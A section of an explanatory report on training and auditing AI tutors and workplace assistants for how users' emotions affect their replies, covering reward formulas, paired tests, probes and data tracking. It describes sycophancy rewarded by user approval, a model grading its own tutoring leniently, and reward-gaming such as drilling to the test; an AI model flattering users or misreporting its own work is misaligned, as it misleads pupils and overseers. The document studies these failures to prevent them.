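Most developers also train models on ratings of the models' replies. If a rater gives each reply one overall score, warmth can make up for a false statement. Suppose accuracy A and tone T each run from 0 to 1, and the training reward is A + 1.5T. A flattering reply to the bracket problem, with A = 0 and T = 1, scores 1.5. A correct but curt reply, with A = 1 and T = 0.2, scores 1.3, so training would favour the flattering reply.

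Lowering the weight on tone would fix this example but might make the model cold. Another solution is to let tone count only if the reply is accurate:

R = A × (1 + T)

The flattering reply now scores 0 and the curt one 1.2. A reply that is both correct and kind, with T = 0.9, scores 1.9, so training still rewards kindness. The two scores can come from different people, such as a maths teacher who judges the verdict and pupils who judge whether the reply was discouraging.

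The GPT-4o update shows the risk of carelessly adding a reward for users' approval. There is less evidence that separate scores solve the problem. Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to match their tone to the type of question, but they used examples rather than separate scores, so their results are only a rough guide to whether separate scores would work.

The formula also depends on a reliable accuracy score, which is harder to get for an employee's draft than for a maths problem because a draft usually has no answer key. A language model may also be too lenient when scoring its own flattering replies. For workplace tasks, raters could instead check specific points, such as whether the reply reported every missing source that an expert had noted in the draft.

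Developers may also apply such training to only some of their products. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update covered free users and the cheapest subscription but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

### Rewarding later learning

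Training could instead reward a tutor when the pupil solves a similar problem without help, perhaps a week later. "You basically had it!" might please the pupil today, but the tutor would get no reward if the pupil later forgot once more to multiply the 3. Developers also wouldn't have to decide in advance how much sympathy or explanation is best, because the pupil's later work would show this.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues tried a short-term version in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), training a model with 7 billion parameters to tutor a student played by another language model. The reward depended on whether the student could solve the problem after the conversation and on whether the tutor had taught well, for instance by not giving away the solution. The researchers could adjust the balance between these two goals, but improving one tended to worsen the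 other. A simulated student doesn't get discouraged and quit, so the experiment couldn't show whether kindness keeps pupils working.

Developers can measure how well responses work by their effect on real students' learning, but this is slow. In a large randomised trial described by Vanacore and colleagues, human tutors received suggestions from a language model as they taught, and their students became 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Detecting an effect of that size takes many students, and a single kind sentence probably has a much smaller effect. The developer also has to work out which of a hundred replies caused the improvement.

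Human review would reduce the risk while a developer collects this evidence. When Google tested LearnLM on the learning platform Eedi, tutors reviewed its messages before students received them, and more than three-quarters of the messages needed no major revision. The tutors' corrections could also become training examples, especially where they restored a verdict the model had softened.

A tutor rewarded for pupils' later results might still learn to drill them on whatever the later test covers, or to push an anxious pupil harder than is good for them because the scores improve. The developer should keep the rules on distress outside the reward, so that higher marks can't offset ignoring a pupil in distress. The system also has to link each conversation to the pupil's later answers, which it can do by saving the pupil's attempts and the tutor's replies under a temporary code, without an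 emotion label.

When a workplace assistant is trained on later results, the result the developer chooses to reward determines whose interests the assistant learns to serve. The developer could reward the assistant when the employee doesn't have to correct a report afterwards. If the developer instead rewarded hours worked or tasks completed by midnight, the assistant could learn to answer "I can't take much more" with whatever keeps the employee working.

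## How to audit an assistant's use of emotion

A developer can train a tutor to mark all pupils by the same standard, whatever their mood, and still not know whether the finished tutor does so. An auditor has to check what the assistant says, what it represents internally and where its data goes, because an assistant can do well on one check and badly on another. For example, a tutor that marks upset pupils fairly may send the label "frustrated" to their teacher. Another may store nothing about its pupils but tell upset ones that their wrong answers are right.

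### A paired test with invented numbers

A paired test gives the assistant the same task with and without an emotional message and compares the replies. For a maths tutor, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Collect problems with pupils' worked answers, some right and some wrong, and have a teacher confirm the correct verdict on each.
2. Write a neutral and a frustrated message for each problem, containing the same facts.
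3. Send each message in a new conversation, with memory off and otherwise the settings that pupils have.
4. Record whether the tutor's verdict is correct, counting a missing or evasive verdict as an error.
5. Count the problems on which the two versions had different results.

Suppose the auditor uses 400 problems. The tutor makes 48 errors with the neutral messages and 72 with the frustrated ones.

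| | Right when frustrated | Wrong when frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when neutral | 312 | 40 | 352 |
| Wrong when neutral | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

Let b be the number of problems the tutor gets wrong only in the frustrated version, c the number it gets wrong only in the neutral version, and n the total. The gap d and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, are:

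d = (b − c) ÷ n = (40 − 16) ÷ 400 = 0.06

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(56 − 1.44) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0185

The tutor's measured accuracy is 6 percentage points lower with frustrated pupils, and the 95% interval (d ± 1.96 × SE) is about 2.4 to 9.6 points. The tutor is very likely less accurate with these pupils, though the true gap could be modest or large.

Pairing helps because some problems are hard whatever the pupil's mood. The tutor got 32 problems wrong both times, and these give no evidence about the effect of frustration. If the auditor had sent neutral messages with one set of 400 problems and frustrated messages with a different set of 400, the same error rates would have given a wider interval, from about 1.1 to 10.9 points. Matching the paired test's precision would take about 740 problems in each set.

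Some verdicts would have changed at random even if the mood had stayed the same. The auditor can estimate how many by sending the neutral messages twice. If the two neutral verdicts differed on 30 problems, about 15 in each direction, chance could explain the 16 errors that appeared only in the neutral version, but not the 40 that appeared only in the frustrated one.

The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, and pass the tutor only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Finding no significant gap isn't enough, since a small test can easily miss one. With a limit of 2 points, and verdicts that differ on 14% of problems as they do here, even a tutor that showed no gap would need about 1,350 problems to pass.

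The auditor should also look at which kinds of errors increased. Approving more wrong answers suggests sycophancy, while rejecting more right ones suggests that the tutor takes discouragement as a sign of poor work. Tone needs a separate score, because a tutor could ignore every feeling without making more errors. For a workplace assistant, the auditor can plant mistakes in drafts and count how many the assistant fails to report when the employee is panicking about a deadline.

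### Changing the emotion without changing the task

If the two messages in a pair differ in content as well as mood, the auditor may not be able to tell which difference changed the assistant's response. For example, if only the frustrated version mentions the pupil's five attempts, the tutor may be responding to the attempts rather than the mood. Before the test, people who don't know its purpose could list the facts and requests in each message, and the auditor could rewrite any pair whose lists differ.

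Any extra sentence, emotional or not, might distract a model. An auditor can test whether that explains the errors by adding a third version with an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as "I'm doing this at the kitchen table".

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, took similar precautions. They had GPT-4o write one-sentence expressions of six emotions to precede test questions, and told it not to change the numbers, facts, scope or difficulty. To check that the artificial wording hadn't caused their results, they had four graduate students write sentences for 250 medical questions. The overall pattern was the same on the 219 questions they could score, but they compared the two with only one model.

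The sentences expressed the speaker's attitude towards the assistant solving the problem. They suit an employee who is annoyed with the software better than a pupil who is ashamed of a wrong answer, so a school would need its own messages. Pupils' real messages would be more natural, but the school would have to collect them, so it may be better to ask teachers to invent some.

### Existing tests and their limits

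Zhao and colleagues tested three models on maths, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, general reasoning and social situations. Emotional sentences usually changed accuracy very little, especially in maths and medicine, and stronger wording changed it only slightly more. The effects varied more on questions about social situations. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also reports small effects on part of a sycophancy benchmark, the largest being a rise in accuracy of about 2.2% after encouragement written by people.

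These results are reassuring about single questions with fixed answers, but they may miss changes that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose which emotional sentence to put before each question. Choosing this way improved accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion every time, which suggests that an emotion can help with one question and hurt with another. If a paired test produced 30 newly wrong verdicts and 30 newly right ones, the difference in accuracy would be zero, even though the pupil's mood might have changed 60 verdicts. An auditor should therefore report both counts and compare their total with the number of verdicts that change between two neutral runs.

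The warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues probably comes closest to the test a school needs, because it combined emotional remarks with users' false beliefs. The researchers wrote five remarks for each type of personal context, assigned them to questions at random and used the same pairings for every model. They compared the original and warm models with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the questions on which the two models' results differ. An auditor could use the same test to compare an assistant's results on neutral and frustrated messages. In the invented example, the results differ on 56 questions, 40 in one direction and 16 in the other. If a fair coin were tossed 56 times, it would split at least that unevenly in roughly one of every 500 attempts.

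The study's method has two limits for this purpose. Its questions covered general knowledge, falsehoods and medicine, not marking a pupil's working. The researchers also excluded refusals from the analysis, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted them as correct, so a model that stopped answering upset users would not have looked less accurate. Refusals matter for a tutor because the pupil still needs to know whether the answer is right.

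GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human annotations of 470 outputs. Half came from a separate test of harmful requests, leaving 235 for the four main question sets, an average of 47 for each of the five model families. That sample is large enough to catch a bad grader, but too small to show whether GPT-4o makes more mistakes on replies to sad users.

An automated grader can be too lenient with a kind reply, as GPT-5.2 may have been when it graded its own tutoring and found no sycophancy. Where possible, the auditor should have the tutor record its verdict on the pupil's answer in a fixed form that a simple program can check. A language model can still help judge whether the wording makes the verdict unclear, but it should see only the answer key and the reply, not the pupil's message. People should check a sample from each version separately, including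 replies the grader passed.

### Testing whole conversations

A tutor that marks the first answer correctly may still give in when the pupil complains. If it has a 3% chance of giving in to each complaint, the chance that it gives in at least once over five complaints is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A test of single messages would miss most of these failures. Pulipaka and colleagues tested workplace and everyday conversations, and nearly all the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

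Pairing is harder in a conversation because the pupil's next message depends on what the tutor has said. The auditor can write the pupil's messages in advance, which keeps the two versions comparable but may produce odd exchanges, such as the pupil complaining about a verdict the tutor never gave. Having a language model play the pupil avoids this, but the two conversations may soon be about different things. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed scripts to measure the gap and simulated pupils to look for failures the scripts missed.

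Simulated pupils may also be unrealistic. For example, a simulated pupil who politely explains every feeling would be a poor test of a tutor for teenagers who mostly type short replies such as "idk". *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes users by their emotional tone, politeness, message length, and whether they give background information all at once or gradually. An auditor could compare simulated pupils with consenting real ones on the same features.

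The auditor should count each pair of conversations as one result, because replies within a conversation aren't independent and counting them separately would make the confidence interval too narrow. The test should also check whether a user's mood affects later conversations. If a pupil writes "I'm just stupid" on Monday and asks a neutral question on Wednesday, the auditor can compare Wednesday's reply with the one given to an account whose messages were neutral on both days. A consistent difference would suggest that the tutor has remembered the mood.

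### What probes show about a model

A paired test can show that frustration affects a tutor's verdicts, but not how the model represents frustration. Researchers can study this representation with probes, the simple classifiers behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard. Probes take as input the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* were small networks attached to several layers of an unchanged model, and they sorted text into six emotions and "neutral".

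A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If every frustrated message in the test contains "stupid" or "fed up", a word list could identify them without any help from the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

U = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

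Suppose a word list identifies 80% of messages correctly, the best possible method would identify 90%, and the probe identifies 85%. Then U is 0.5, because the probe gains only 5 of the 10 points available beyond the word list, a weaker result than 85% suggests. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including Chen and colleagues' work on users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their results.

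Probes can also fail on conversations unlike those used to train them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for traits such as gender, education and trust in AI. The probes were trained on conversations that opened with an explicit cue about the user. They scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on more conversations of this kind, but only about 0.4 on natural ones. A probe for frustration could fail in the same way if its training messages all said "I'm frustrated".

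Sofroniew and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion inside Claude. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

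Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the emotion affects the reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can contain information from earlier processing that the rest of the model never uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) give an example from two small Qwen models. Their probes told positive tweets from negative ones 89% and 91% of the time, using only the models' representations of eight emotions.

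The researchers then removed the emotion information from the activations and had the models classify the tweets themselves. To control for the effect of disturbing the model, they also removed random information, changing the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion information lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random information did. On film reviews, the extra losses were under one point and could have been due to chance. The models may store the same information elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that they make little use of it. But it does show that a probe's accuracy can greatly overstate how much a model depends on what the probe detects.

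*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should confirm in other ways, such as by changing the activations. An auditor could keep the pupil's message the same, strengthen or weaken the model's representation of frustration, and see whether the verdict changes more often than it does after a random change of equal size to the activations. The auditor might be able to adapt Reichman and colleagues' method of changing the emotion a model perceives for this test.

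Holmov and colleagues made this kind of change for other user traits. They compressed a model's information about the user into 128 numbers, edited them and put them back. In a Llama model, this changed answers about the targeted trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a more common method and 13% for a random change. It also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time, so the edit wasn't very precise. Editing the user's apparent intent also affected whether the models refused identical harmful requests. A model's inferences about its user can therefore influence its reply, although the study didn't test emotion.

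Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's emotion representations directly. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely, but when the researchers strengthened its "loving" representation, it encouraged the user to treat the paintings as a gift. Strengthening "happy" or "calm" also increased sycophancy, while weakening any of the three made the replies harsher. These representations track whichever emotion is relevant in the text, which may not be the user's, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude becomes sycophantic because it has detected a user's sadness.

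A tutor fails the audit if its verdicts on students' work become less accurate when students are frustrated, whatever probes of the model show. A school can reject it without waiting for this research. A representation of frustration isn't a reason to fail a tutor whose verdicts are unaffected, since any model that understands "I'm just stupid" probably has one. Probes are most useful to a developer trying to find out why a tutor failed.

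A probe for frustration is an emotion detector, so an employer that ran one on its staff's messages would be doing what opponents of emotion inference object to. From January 2027, it would probably also be breaking the law in California. Auditors should instead use invented messages or messages from volunteers.

### Where the data goes

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, shows why testing an assistant's replies isn't enough. On 31 March 2026, the company accidentally published some of the program's source code, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code appears to search users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was negative. The search uses a fixed list of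 text patterns, not AI.

*Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, by Tangermann, quotes a reply in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the tracking. He said that the company uses the signal to judge whether people are having a good experience and displays it on a dashboard. Developers who read the code said that the signal doesn't change the assistant's replies. A paired test would therefore not have detected the tracking, however many messages the auditor sent.

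Counting complaints is a sensible way to tell whether a new version of a product is worse, and the company may need only the total. It is unclear from Cherny's reply how long Anthropic keeps the signal or whether anyone can trace it to a particular user. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is a separate question from how simple the detector is. She warned that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product. If an employer had this signal with names attached, it could rank its staff by how often they swear at the software.

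To find records like these, an auditor needs to trace a message through every system that receives it.

| Where to look | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | How long does the provider keep them, and do backups last longer? Who can search or download them? |
| Memory | Does anything about the user's mood carry over into a new conversation? |
| Product analytics | Does the software record events such as "negative message", and with whose account? |
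| Dashboards and alerts | Who sees them, and how small a group can they show? |
| Other companies | Which suppliers receive the messages, and may they use them for training? |

To check whether an assistant records a user's emotions, the auditor can send the same tasks from two test accounts with identical settings at about the same time, adding "I'm fed up with this" on one of them. The auditor then asks for everything the school and the provider hold on both accounts. The chat logs will differ, but if the account with the added message also has an extra label, score or alert, the system has recorded the emotion. After the promised deletion date, the auditor should repeat the request, including the backups.

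Test accounts may miss a label that appears only after weeks of use, or a report that someone runs once a year, so the auditor also needs to read the software's configuration and interview the people who run it. A list of everyone who has opened or exported the logs would show whether managers have been reading them, which test accounts can't reveal.

The contract with the provider should cover what the auditor can't see directly. A promise not to share "personal data" may leave room for disputes about scores or summaries derived from a chat, so the contract should name inferred emotions. It should ban recording or reporting them, except under an agreed crisis protocol, and apply the same ban to the provider's suppliers. It should also set deletion dates and require notice before a new analytics feature starts. Finally, it should give the auditor a right to inspect the records, because otherwise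 a school could discover a breach only through a leak.

### Who should audit, and with what access

Neither the developer nor the deployer should be the only auditor. The developer can run every kind of test but has the most to lose from a bad result, and the deployer may be the one misusing the data. An independent auditor that the deployer and users' representatives choose together would be more credible, especially if its fee doesn't depend on the result and the users' representatives receive the full report. The auditor should keep some test problems secret so that the developer can't train the assistant on them.

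A school can run paired tests on any tutor it has an account for, but should check that the provider's terms allow automated testing. It can inspect its own settings and exports, but usually not the provider's analytics. Probes require access to the model itself. Khan, Holmov and their colleagues used models that anyone can download, whereas Sofroniew and his colleagues could study Claude because they work for Anthropic. For most commercial assistants, an outside auditor would have to ask the developer to run the probes or provide supervised access. A small school can't realistically negotiate this alone, but a group of school districts might.

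Unions often have less access than schools. An employee can send a few test messages, but an employer might treat hundreds of fake complaints as misuse of the assistant. A union could bargain for test accounts with the same settings as employees' accounts, and for a list of every report managers can generate. The contract clause that requires Kaiser to notify nurses of new technology helps, but a notice doesn't show whether the technology scores emotions. In the EU, employees can also request copies of the personal data their employer holds about them, and a union could help its members compare what they receive.

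Regulators have powers that customers lack. Data protection authorities in the EU can order a company to hand over information and can inspect its premises, and California's Labor Commissioner can enforce the state's ban on inferring workers' emotions. But officials first need a reason to investigate. A union's paired test of the data records could provide one, since a "frustrated" label on a single test account is stronger evidence than a suspicion that the chatbot is monitoring workers' emotions.

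An audit also goes out of date. A new version of the model can change how a tutor responds to a plea, and an administrator can quickly switch on a dashboard. The deployer should repeat a short paired test after every model update and check the data again whenever the settings or suppliers change.

### Testing for group differences without collecting more data

A tutoring assistant could pass an audit on average and still treat some groups worse, such as autistic pupils or those writing in a second language. To check for this, an auditor needs to know which pupils belong to which group, and often how they felt. Schools that want to protect privacy avoid collecting this information.

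Results for small groups are even less certain. Suppose 50 of the 400 problems in the paired test come with messages in the style of second-language writers. The tutor gets five of these wrong only in the frustrated version and two wrong only in the neutral version. The gap is again 6 points, but the interval now runs from about −4 to 16, so the auditor can't tell whether these pupils do worse than the others, or even whether frustration affects them. The auditor would need hundreds of problems for each group to get a useful answer.

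Invented messages can provide those numbers without personal data. It would be better to have people from each group write them than to have a language model imitate, for example, an autistic pupil's writing. Testing the tutor on these messages would show whether it treats certain wording unfairly, but not how often real pupils use that wording.

For questions that need real people, the auditor could recruit paid volunteers from outside the school, who would agree to say which group they belong to and report their feelings during test sessions. The auditor would keep these answers from the school and the developer, and delete them after calculating the results. Volunteers may differ from pupils who would never sign up, but it is reasonable to accept this limitation to avoid building a permanent record of every pupil's disability, first language and moods. Even with such a record, a school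 with three autistic pupils shouldn't publish a separate result for them, because their classmates could easily guess whom it describes.
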